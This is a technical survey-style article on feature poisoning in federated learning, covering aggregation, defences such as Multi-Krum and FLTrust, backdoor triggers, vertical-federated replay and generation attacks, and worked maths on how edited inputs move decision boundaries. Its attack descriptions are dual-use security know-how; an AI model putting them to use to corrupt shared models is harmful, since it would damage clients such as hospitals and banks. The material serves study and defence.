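# Feature poisoning in federated learning

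## Federated learning and the ways its training can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change, or update, to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. In a feature poisoning attack, a malicious client alters the input values of some of its training data. This corrupts the client's update to the shared model and shifts the boundaries it learns between classes. The server cannot inspect the data for tampering because they never leave the client.

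McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because typed messages and photographs are useful for training but too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey, reports that Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard. The survey calls this the cross-device setting. A server might pick 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from millions or more, and any one device will probably take part only once. In the other setting, cross-silo, the clients are between 2 and 100 organisations, most of them present in every round. Hospitals and banks are the typical clients in *BadFU* (2025), a paper on attacks in the cross-silo setting. An attacker inside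 one of ten hospitals takes part throughout training, and so has much more opportunity to interfere than an attacker with one phone among millions.

### One round of training

In a classification task, each training sample consists of an input and a label that names the input's class. The sample's features are the values that make up the input. For example, each image in MNIST, a widely used collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so each sample has 784 features (the brightness of each pixel) and a label from 0 to 9. In horizontal federated learning, the usual setting for work on poisoning, all clients use the same features and set of labels, but their samples differ.

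A trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the border between regions of different classes, and training moves it. In stochastic gradient descent, the client repeatedly computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on a small batch of samples, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends on both inputs and labels, so changing either can change the parameters that training produces.

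A round begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$, makes one or more passes over its own $n_k$ samples, and arrives at slightly different parameters. The difference between the new parameters and $w_t$ is its update, $\Delta_k$. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model. FedAvg, the aggregation rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, weights each client by its share of the samples:

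$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round and $n_{S_t}$ is the total number of samples they hold. Then the next round starts. Avent and colleagues say that a phone application usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Averaging the clients' updates weakens an attack. In their MNIST experiments, McMahan and colleagues gave 600 images to each of 100 clients and mostly used ten clients per round, so each had a weight of one tenth. Suppose that, for a single parameter, nine honest clients return an update of +0.2 and the tenth, which has trained on poisoned data, returns −0.8. The average is (9 × 0.2 − 0.8) / 10 = +0.1, compared with +0.2 if all ten had been honest. Poisoning has changed the client's own update by 1.0 and the shared model by 0.1, and the parameter still moves in the honest direction, at half the speed.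 The server also picks this client in only about one round in ten, and the honest updates in between can undo some of the damage.

An attacker may be able to change the weights or the updates in this sum. Under FedAvg, a client's weight depends on its number of samples, which the server has no direct way to count. If the poisoned client has 5,400 samples (or 600, copied nine times), it carries half the weight and the average drops to −0.3. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out how easy such inflation is, but focuses more on sybils, extra clients that one attacker creates or controls, each with its own share of the average. A client that ignores its data can also send −9.8, which brings the average to −0.8, the same result as if the other nine clients had not taken part. A client that alters its data and then trains by the rules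 cannot do this, because it has to send whatever update the training produces.

### Heterogeneity

The example assumed that the honest clients agree. Usually they don't, because their data differ, and the name for such differences between the clients' data distributions is heterogeneity. Avent and colleagues distinguish several kinds:

- The features may differ: people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width.
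- The labels may occur in different proportions, as with photographs of kangaroos, which come mostly from Australia.
- The same label may go with different features. Parked cars in winter have snow on them only in some places.
- The same features may carry different labels, for instance when people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Differences between clients' data slow ordinary training. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients examples of only two of the ten digits, one version of their algorithm needed 229 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 20 rounds when they shuffled the digits evenly.

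An uneven split of the data among clients can also keep honest clients from diluting an attack. Fung and colleagues set up ten honest clients, each with the images of a single digit, and added malicious clients whose images of 1 were labelled 7. This is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the inputs. With one malicious client, the final model classified 35.9 percent of the 1s in the test set as 7s. With two, the figure was 96.2 percent. The two malicious clients were a small share of the twelve, but only one honest client had any images of 1, so they outnumbered the honest clients two to one for that digit. The split was extremely uneven and the model was simple, but the experiment shows that a client's share of the total weight can be a poor guide to its influence over a particular class. *BadFU* applies the same reasoning to a hospital that specialises in certain diseases and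 so holds a large part of all the samples for them. An attacker who compromises that hospital gains considerable influence over those classes.

Researchers mostly simulate heterogeneity by dividing an existing dataset by label. Avent and colleagues noted this in 2019, and Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, find that studies still often use MNIST with two labels per client. This suits feature poisoning research poorly, because the honest clients most likely to resemble a feature poisoner are those with unusual inputs (such as odd handwriting or images from a different scanner), and a split by label does not deliberately create such clients. FEMNIST comes closer because it groups about 800,000 handwritten characters by writer.

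### Kinds of attack and their goals

Poisoning attacks interfere with training and so change the finished model, while evasion attacks leave the model unchanged and alter an input after training, when the model is used. The best-known form of evasion is the adversarial example, an input with a small change computed to make a given model err. Federated learning makes this change easier to compute because the server sends the current model to every client it picks. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022), an attacker with one ordinary client has access to the shared model, the client's own trained model and the client's own data. The attacker normally can't see other clients' data or individual updates.

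Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker manipulates. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the features or labels of the training samples, or both, and the client then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, like the client that sent −9.8. A model poisoner could send any update that poisoned data would produce, so model poisoning is at least as powerful. Avent and colleagues suspected in 2019 that it is strictly more powerful but knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning requires less access, because an attacker who can't control the training software may still be able to tamper with what a sensor or an app records.

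Attacks can be classified by goal as well as by method. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. A targeted attack aims to cause particular errors, such as classifying 1s as 7s, while leaving the model's other outputs unchanged so that nobody notices. A backdoor is a targeted attack that uses a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to inputs and that the model learns to link with a chosen class. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and trains the model to label them as birds. The model then labels any green car with the mark as a bird but still labels unmarked green cars as cars.

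Sources define "targeted" and "backdoor" attacks differently. Avent and colleagues use the terms as synonyms, and count as a backdoor an attack that makes the model classify every green car as a bird, with no mark added to the image. In the literature on adversarial examples, "targeted" has a narrower meaning, which is that the attacker wants one specific wrong class, while an untargeted attacker would accept any. Sources also disagree about whether backdoor attacks change the labels. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as leaving the labels unchanged, whereas the backdoors that Fung and colleagues consider come with false labels. Both kinds exist, so comparing feature poisoning with label flipping requires checking whether each experiment changed the labels.

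Nearly all of this work uses two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test samples that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of relevant test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Which inputs are relevant depends on the attack. Fung and colleagues use the 1s in the test set and count an attack as successful when the model classifies them as 7s. For a backdoor, the relevant inputs would normally be those that carry the trigger. An untargeted attack needs no separate success rate, because the loss of clean accuracy already measures its success. One such attack, in *FLTrust*, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), raised the error rate on MNIST from 10 to 90 percent, the same error rate as random guessing among ten digits.

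Measuring a targeted attack requires accuracy on both the attacked class and the other classes. In the experiment by Fung and colleagues, two malicious clients reduced accuracy on the digit 1 from 96.5 percent to zero, but accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 percent. The average over all ten digits would be nearly 80 percent, from which a reader could hardly tell that the model misclassified every 1.

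### What the server can examine

The server has no access to the samples, so its defences have to work on the updates. The simplest option is to replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that discounts suspicious updates. Four such rules come up often.

Multi-Krum scores each update by its average squared distance to its nearest neighbours among the updates, then averages only the updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced the original rule, Krum, which keeps only the update with the lowest score. "Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum, although nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

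*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses trimmed mean, which treats each parameter separately, discarding a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest.

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset of perhaps 100 samples and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. It drops those that point the opposite way and rescales the rest to the length of its own update, so that no client gains influence by sending a very large one.

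Fung and colleagues propose FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the influence of groups of clients whose updates keep pointing in nearly the same direction. Honest clients have varied data, so their updates should vary too, and a group whose updates stay this similar is probably working toward the same goal.

The first two of these do very well on the numerical example. Trimmed mean, set to drop one value at each end, discards the −0.8 along with one honest value and returns +0.2, as if there had been no attack. Multi-Krum, configured for one malicious client and nine retained updates, also discards the −0.8. But the example is an easy case, because the honest clients agree perfectly and there is only one parameter. The larger of the two MNIST networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters. When data is heterogeneous across clients, an honest client can also be the outlier.

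All four rules also require the server to see each client's update separately, but an update can reveal the data behind it. In a keyboard model, some parameters may change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the changed parameters can show which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol to prevent this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns the total and nothing about any single update. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the guarantee in the same terms.

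With secure aggregation, the server in the example would receive only the sum of the ten updates, +1.0. It could not distinguish a round in which all ten clients sent +0.1 from one in which nine sent +0.2 and one sent −0.8. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that the service does not use secure aggregation, and the other three rules, in their ordinary form, depend on the same assumption.

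## What counts as feature poisoning

Different kinds of tampering can produce the same update, so a definition of feature poisoning has to start with what the attacker changed on the client before training began.

Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ samples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label. The attacker chooses some of them, whose indices form the set $P$, and replaces each chosen input $x_i$ with an altered input $x'_i$. The client then trains on the dataset

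$$D'_k = \{(x'_i, y_i) : i \in P\} \cup \{(x_i, y_i) : i \notin P\}, \qquad x'_i \in F(x_i)$$

Here $F(x_i)$ is the feasible set, the inputs that the attacker may substitute for $x_i$. After the substitution, the client runs the training procedure that the server prescribed and returns the resulting update unaltered. The attacker aims to change what the shared model learns. The labels and the number of samples stay the same, so the client's weight under FedAvg does too.

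*FedNIA* (2025), a paper on a defence, gives a similar definition under the name "sample poisoning". Each input becomes $x_i + \Delta x$ with probability $\gamma$ and keeps its label. In a targeted version, the attacker alters only the samples of one class. The formula sets no limit on $\Delta x$, so the definition also covers changes that give the same result as label flipping. For example, an attacker could overwrite an MNIST image of a 1 with a picture of a 7 and keep the label 1, which is also what flipping the label of a genuine 7 would produce. Requiring a valid image doesn't rule this out, because a 7 is a valid image. To distinguish the two attacks, the feasible set has to limit how far $x'_i$ may move from $x_i$, for instance with a maximum change per pixel.

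For other kinds of data, validity is the harder condition to meet. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that altered network traffic or program files must still respect the constraints of their application, and that methods developed for images can't be applied directly because they produce impossible inputs. NIST is discussing evasion, but this applies equally to training data.

The neighbouring attacks differ in what the client trains on, or in whether the update comes from honest training at all:

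| Attack | Data the client trains on | Update the client sends |
|---|---|---|
| Feature poisoning | some pairs $(x, y)$ become $(x', y)$ | result of honest training |
| Label flipping | some pairs become $(x, y')$ | result of honest training |
| Joint edit | some pairs become $(x', y')$ | result of honest training |
| Injected samples | the original pairs plus new ones | result of honest training |
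| Model poisoning | any, or none | whatever the attacker writes |
| Test-time evasion | unaltered | result of honest training; the attacker alters an input later |

*PoiCGAN* (2026), an attack based on "feature-label joint perturbation", is an example of a joint edit. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) counts both changed and added samples as data poisoning, since neither alters the local learning process. However, adding samples raises $n_k$ and therefore the client's weight under FedAvg, so an experiment that adds poisoned samples may be measuring the effect of the extra weight as well as the poison.

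### Clean labels, dirty labels and other names

The attack has several names. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) calls it a "noisy features attack", in which the adversary adds noise to the features but leaves the labels unchanged. *RobustFed* counts backdoors as the same type of attack, whereas *FedNIA* lists them separately. The survey *Federated Learning* (2024) also uses the term "sample poisoning", but more broadly, to cover noise, added patterns and extra malicious examples.

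Many authors instead use the term clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged, and contrast it with dirty-label poisoning, which makes them false. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) explain in *Threats to Federated Learning* that the attacker cannot change the labels because some process certifies that each sample belongs to its class. They also require the change to the input to be imperceptible. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus tools or other outside methods assign the labels.

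Under Lyu and colleagues' definition, adding enough noise to make a digit unreadable would not be clean-label poisoning, even though the label is unchanged. It would still be feature poisoning if the feasible set allowed that much noise. Pasting a 7 over a 1 also leaves the label unchanged, but makes it false. An unchanged label is reliably true only when the feasible set is small.

In federated learning, a malicious client normally holds its own labels and could change them too. The clean-label restriction makes sense when the labels come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. For example, an attacker might be able to alter the scans that a hospital's machine records but not the diagnoses that doctors attach to them. An attacker might also leave labels alone to avoid detection. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), dirty-label poisoning is generally easier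 to detect because the mismatch between input and label is more apparent. Noticing that mismatch requires looking at the samples, which the server can't do, so clean labels mostly help against checks that the client's own staff or software might run.

Some sources use the terms in conflicting ways. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (2022) describes clean-label poisoning as a backdoor attack that adds malicious data rather than changing existing data, which would exclude feature poisoning. Lyu and colleagues instead discuss backdoors under dirty-label poisoning.

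### Borderline cases

If a faulty hospital scanner adds streaks to some images and doctors still label them correctly, the client trains on the same pairs $(x', y)$ and returns the same update as it would if an attacker had added the streaks. Nguyen and colleagues define data poisoning as intentional, so the scanner fault does not count, but the server has no way to check intent. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) observe in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a detector cannot distinguish an untargeted attack from an arbitrary system failure. Attackers can also exploit this resemblance. NIST describes industrial plants that retrain their attack detectors on data from daily operation. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to miss a real attack later.

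Feature poisoning can also be deliberate when no client is malicious. An outsider may tamper with data before an honest client collects them, and NIST notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. This fits the definition, which requires only that the client train on altered inputs. But the outsider doesn't receive the shared model each round, and so would have to compute any adversarial perturbation on a substitute model. There may also be no original input. If someone sticks tape on a road sign before a car photographs it, $x_i$ has to stand for the photograph the car would have taken without the tape.

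Adding a trigger to training inputs without relabelling them is feature poisoning, but the attack also needs a second step after training. For example, a client might stamp a small mark on some of its pictures of birds and leave the label "bird". The attack succeeds only when the attacker puts the same mark on a picture of something else and the model calls it a bird. Backdoors of this kind came after BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST names as the first backdoor poisoning attack. BadNets also relabelled the stamped images, so it is a joint edit of features and labels.

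The mark can be a shift in existing feature values instead of an obvious pattern. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the attacker finds the most informative features with SHAP, a method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a model's output. In 10 percent of the benign samples, the attacker moves those features toward values typical of malicious samples and keeps the label "benign". The study measures success on malicious test samples whose features the attacker has edited in the same way. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how the poisoned model would classify unedited malicious samples, and it isn't comparable with results for attacks that leave test inputs unchanged.

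The remaining case is a generated sample that resembles no original. A client might train a generative model, use it to produce an image from scratch, label the image and add it to the dataset. This is injection, because there was no pair $(x, y)$ for the image to replace. If the client also deletes a real sample, one could call the new image an altered version of the deleted one, but only if the feasible set is so large that the definition excludes nothing. An attack that uses a generator can still be ordinary feature poisoning, as in a clean-label attack mentioned by NIST, where a generative model produces noise that the attacker adds to real training samples.

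### The redundancy argument

Lyu and colleagues argue that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning, because poisoned data only change some of the updates, which a model poisoner can write directly. If this is right, feature poisoning may not deserve separate study, because a server that could withstand any update from its malicious clients would also withstand altered features. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) repeats the claim more cautiously, stating that model poisoning "is believed to subsume" data poisoning.

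The argument seems right about which updates an attacker could send, but it assumes that the attacker can write the update, and some attackers can't. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model poisoner has to break into a phone and bypass the operating system's security, while a data poisoner only has to influence what the phone stores. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would be a million phones against 100,000. These ceilings are informed guesses based on earlier literature and discussions with practitioners, but it is plausible that data poisoning can reach more clients. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* also points out that people without expertise can carry out data poisoning.

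The difference in access may matter even more when the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, which sign contracts with each other and have professionals to maintain their software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in that setting and treat data poisoning as the realistic threat.

Some clients can't change their training code because it runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose code outsiders cannot alter while it runs. Such an environment can also prove to a remote party which code it ran (*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, 2023). *SecFL* (2021) runs each client's local training inside one, as does more recent work such as *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025). If the protection holds, a malicious client can no longer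 write its own update, and its main remaining method of attack is to manipulate the data. *SecFL* also aims to protect the input data from modification, but a protected environment can only guarantee that the data haven't changed since they entered it, not that the camera or scanner recorded them accurately.

So the redundancy argument fails for attackers who reach only the data. It is stronger against a hybrid attacker, who reads the current model, computes perturbations against it and then trains honestly on the result. Shejwalkar and colleagues reject this attack as unrealistic on phones, where the model in training is separate from the one the app uses for predictions. Reading the model in training requires breaking into the device, and anyone who has done that could send manipulated updates instead. The hybrid attack makes sense only if the client's system protects the training code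 but leaves the model readable, and *SecFL* encrypts the model as well. Attacks that use adversarial perturbations need either a system that meets this condition or a good enough substitute for the real model.

Data poisoning is still not a large threat. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both attacks against plain averaging, each with its maximum share of malicious clients. On FEMNIST, data poisoning by 0.1 percent of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 percent, while model poisoning by a tenth as many clients lowered it to 73.4 percent. On Purchase, another benchmark, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and model poisoning by 9.0. The researchers found data poisoning completely ineffective when the clients were up to a hundred organisations. However, their data poisoning flipped labels, so the experiments do not directly measure the effect of altering features.

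### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns of the same records, whereas horizontal clients hold complete, labelled samples. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen et al., 2024) gives the example of a mall, a bank and a video platform that share customers. The mall wants to predict what a customer will buy. It is the active party because it holds the labels, which are what past customers bought. The bank and the video platform are passive parties, which contribute only features.

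Training begins by matching the records, for instance by customer ID. For customer $i$, party $k$ feeds its own features $x_i^k$ through a local model and obtains an embedding $h_i^k$, a short list of numbers that summarises them. The active party or a server joins the embeddings and feeds them to a top model, which makes the prediction:

$$\hat{y}_i = G(h_i^1, h_i^2, \dots, h_i^M)$$

The active party compares $\hat{y}_i$ with the true label, and each party receives the gradients it needs to adjust its local model. The parties do not average updates, and none holds a complete copy of the model, so predictions for new customers also need every party's embedding. As Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ADI*, a horizontal client can predict alone once it has the model. A malicious client can therefore affect other clients' predictions only through what it did in training, while a malicious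 passive party can also influence each new prediction through the embedding it sends.

A passive party has no labels, so it cannot flip them or make joint edits. It can alter only its features or the embeddings it makes from them, but it may still want to know the labels in order to choose which records to alter. *LEA* (2026) reports that a passive party can infer the labels without any labelled examples if its records fall into natural groups. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), however, concludes that the high accuracy of existing attacks is "largely an illusion" that depends on features and labels happening to align closely. According to *HASSLE* (2025), wrong guesses about labels caused earlier attacks to poison records of the wrong class.

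*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines tampering in training with tampering at prediction. In the replay attack, which takes place after training, the malicious party finds records that the joint model confidently assigns to the class the party wants, such as approved loans, and stores its own embeddings for them. When an accomplice applies for a loan, the party sends a stored embedding in place of the true one. In the generation attack, the party sends a computed embedding instead of a stored one. Since it can't see the top model or the other party's data, it makes small changes to its embedding, observes how the predicted probabilities change, and keeps moving the embedding in the direction that favours the chosen class.

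Both attacks work poorly when the top model gives the party's features little weight. An optional poisoning phase, the only part that takes place during training, is meant to raise that weight. The party adds the same random noise vector to its embeddings for 1 percent of the records in the chosen class, so that the top model learns to link the noise with the class. To do this, the party must know the labels of those few records. At prediction, the replay attack adds the noise to the stored embedding, and the generation attack starts its search from the noise.

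On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the malicious party held half of each image and tried to make the model classify airplanes as automobiles. Qiu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of test samples that the model assigns to the chosen class after the replacement. Poisoning only 50 images raised this rate from nearly 60 to over 90 percent for the generation attack and from 30 to 47 percent for the replay attack. The choice of classes favoured the attacker, since automobiles were the easiest of the nine possible targets for airplanes in a separate test of the generation attack with 30 percent of the features. Success rates for other pairs in that test ranged from 87 percent (horses as deer) to 0.01 percent (horses as automobiles).

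Poisoning alone, with the noise added again at prediction, mostly failed. When the party held 30 percent of the features, the success rate was near zero, rising to just over 10 percent when the party poisoned 9 percent of the class. But poisoning alone succeeded on two of the binary tasks, advertising clicks and film reviews, when the party held more than half the features.

These results are only indirect evidence about feature poisoning, because the noise goes into the embeddings and not into the raw features. The two aren't quite interchangeable, although Qiu and colleagues deliberately treat them that way. A party that can write any embedding has the same kind of freedom as a model poisoner, whereas one that can alter only its customers' records is limited to the embeddings that some valid record would produce.

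Pang and colleagues study a purely test-time attack that uses what they call adversarial dominating inputs. A dominating input fixes the joint prediction almost regardless of what the other parties send. Formally, $x_A^*$ is dominating if the variance of the joint output, taken over the other parties' possible inputs, is at most some small $\epsilon$. An ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, changes the prediction for one particular record, and its effect would probably vanish if the other party's half of the record were different. Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist for two common designs, logistic regression and split neural networks. The attacker can use them to control the result and to collect most of the payment in systems that reward each party for its contribution to a prediction.

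In the experiments, an input counted as dominating if it forced the chosen label for at least 95 percent of the other party's test inputs. The attacker had no access to the other party's model and kept its changes within the normal variation of each feature, which amounts to a feasible set, though it isn't called one. On MNIST, with each party holding half of every digit, the changes raised the share of the attacker's inputs that dominated from 0.87 to 33.9 percent. On CIFAR-10 the share rose from 2.63 to 91.3 percent. On a credit dataset it rose from 25.0 to 54.1 percent, so the final figure overstates the attack's effect. The attacker also needed a few accomplices to submit records to the other party, which for MNIST meant 20 images.

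Later attacks on vertical systems also focus on prediction. In *VTarbel* (2025), a passive party turns malicious only after training and must keep its altered features within valid ranges while avoiding the active party's anomaly detector. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a "backdoor" attack in which every party follows the training protocol. The attacker records embeddings during training, infers their labels and later uses them to prepare what the paper calls the poison. This is evasion rather than poisoning, because training produces the same model as it would if every party were honest.

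## How changed inputs move a decision boundary

Logistic regression is a simple classifier in which one can follow an altered input all the way to the boundary. It has one parameter per feature, plus an offset, which can be treated as the parameter of an extra feature that always equals 1. For an input $x$ and parameters $\theta$, the model's prediction is the probability of class 1:

$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top x}}$$

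The boundary lies where $\theta^\top x = 0$, because there the two classes are equally probable.

### The pull of a single sample

With labels $y$ of 0 or 1, the loss on one sample is $-\log p$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is 0. In both cases the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta^\top x$ is $p-y$. The derivative of $\theta^\top x$ with respect to $\theta$ is $x$, so the chain rule gives

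$$\nabla_\theta L(x,y) = (p-y)\,x$$

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the same gradient, with labels coded as −1 and +1. Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the parameters, so each sample moves them along the line of its own input vector, and moves them further when the model's error on that sample is larger.

A sample's label affects only the error term, $p-y$, so flipping it reverses the sample's pull on the parameters and may change its strength, but keeps it on the same line. The input determines that line, scales the pull and also changes $p$. If all parameters are zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every input. Ignoring the offset, a sample with features (1, 2) and label 1 then has a pull of (0.5, 1). Flipping the label changes the pull to (−0.5, −1). If the attacker instead keeps the label and changes the features to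 (3, −2), the pull becomes (1.5, −1), which no relabelling of the original sample could produce.

For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately

$$(p-y)\,\delta + p(1-p)\,(\theta^\top\delta)\,x$$

The term with $\delta$ alone adds a pull in a new direction, and the other rescales the old pull because the prediction has changed. Both are close to zero when the model already classifies the sample correctly and confidently, so a small edit to such a sample does very little. The attacker needs either samples near the boundary or edits large enough to cause a misclassification.

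How far the finished model moves also depends on the other samples, which pull back. If training reaches the minimum of the average loss over $n$ samples, Koh and Liang's approximation for replacing $x$ with $x'$ is

$$\hat\theta' - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(x',y) - \nabla_\theta L(x,y)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The curvature is lower in directions where the other samples vary little, so the same change in gradient shifts the parameters more in those directions. Koh and Liang tested a closely related formula, for removing a sample, by retraining a logistic regression on MNIST, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

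### Noise and the number of local steps

For a linear fit, the effect of noise can be calculated exactly. Suppose the true relation is $y = \beta x$ plus unrelated error, and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Now a client adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to every input. The covariance stays at $\beta$, because the noise has nothing to do with $y$, but the variance doubles and the slope falls to $\beta/2$. In general, noise of variance $\sigma_U^2$ multiplies the slope by

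$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation and usually see it when variables are measured poorly. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, discuss it for political scientists, who can only estimate traits such as a voter's ideology.

Suppose 20 percent of the clients add this noise to all their inputs and all clients hold equally many samples. The result depends on how long each client trains before it returns its update. If every client takes one gradient step on all its data, the average update equals one step on the pooled data. The average input variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so training converges to a slope of $\beta/1.2$, or 0.83$\beta$. If every client instead trains until it reaches its own best fit, the honest clients return $\beta$ and the others return $\beta/2$, which average to 0.90$\beta$.

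Most federated training falls somewhere in between. A client whose inputs have variance $v$ and which takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ covers a share $1-(1-\eta v)^K$ of the distance to its own best fit. This follows from a formula that Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, derives for quadratic losses. The shared model settles at the average of the local fits, weighted by these shares. For a step size of 0.1:

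| Local steps per round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | until converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared slope, as a multiple of $\beta$ | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The noisy clients have the most influence when local training is short. Their inputs vary twice as much, which makes their loss twice as steep, so a single step moves them twice as large a fraction of the distance to their own fit. They are a fifth of the clients but have a third of the effective weight. Longer local training brings their weight back down to a fifth.

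Longer local training can increase the error caused by poisoned inputs, so it is not a defence. If the same clients halve their inputs instead of adding noise, their own slope doubles to 2$\beta$, but the variance of their inputs falls to 0.25, so their loss is shallow and one step changes their model only slightly. With one step per round, the shared slope is $\beta$ × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 1.06$\beta$. With full local training it is 1.20$\beta$, so the error rises from 6 to 20 percent with the same attackers and data.

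These gaps arise because the clients' data differ, and poisoning is only one possible cause of that difference. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves that FedAvg can miss the best pooled fit in a linear regression whenever clients take more than one local step, even with exact gradients and a small step size. The problem disappears if all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For that case with quadratic losses, the thesis *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) describes how a single round can suffice if the clients take enough local steps.

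Wang also calculates the largest possible gap for a given amount of disagreement, measured by the clients' gradients at the best pooled fit. With $\beta = 1$ and the disagreement in the noise example, the maximum is 0.083, while the actual gap between one step and full local training is 0.067. If half the clients added noise, the two slopes would be 0.67 and 0.75, and the gap would reach the maximum.

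### Why symmetric noise can leave the boundary in place

Halving the slope may not change any of a classifier's decisions, though it matters a great deal if the model predicts a quantity. For example, two equally common classes might have one feature, $x$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around −1 for class 0 and around +1 for class 1. The log-odds of class 1 are then $2x$, so logistic regression learns a slope of 2, an offset of 0 and a boundary at $x = 0$.

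If every client adds noise of variance 1 to all its inputs, the log-odds become $x$ and the slope falls to 1. The noise moves samples left and right equally often, so the class means don't change and the boundary stays at 0. At $x = 1$ the probability of class 1 drops from 0.88 to 0.73. The model makes the same decisions with less confidence, so its accuracy on clean data remains 84.1 percent. The noise would cause harm only where somebody uses the probability itself, such as in a hospital that refers patients with scores above 0.8.

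Symmetric noise leaves the boundary in place only if the two classes are equally common. If class 1 makes up only 20 percent of the samples, the model needs an offset of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With a slope of 2, this puts the clean boundary at 1.39/2 = 0.69. The noise halves the slope but doesn't change the offset, so the boundary moves to 1.39. The model then misses 65 percent of class-1 cases, up from 38 percent.

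With more than one feature, noise can also rotate the boundary. If the balanced classes have a second feature that behaves like the first and is independent of it within each class, logistic regression weights both equally. If every client then adds noise of variance 1 to the first feature only, that feature's weight halves while the other stays the same. The boundary turns by about 18 degrees, and the error rate on clean data rises from 7.9 to 9.0 percent.

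### Moving samples across the boundary

An attacker who chooses the direction of the edits can move the boundary even when the classes are balanced. With the classes still at −1 and +1, an even simpler classifier puts its threshold midway between the estimated class means. On clean data the threshold is 0, and the classifier misses 15.9 percent of class-1 cases, because that share of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation below its mean.

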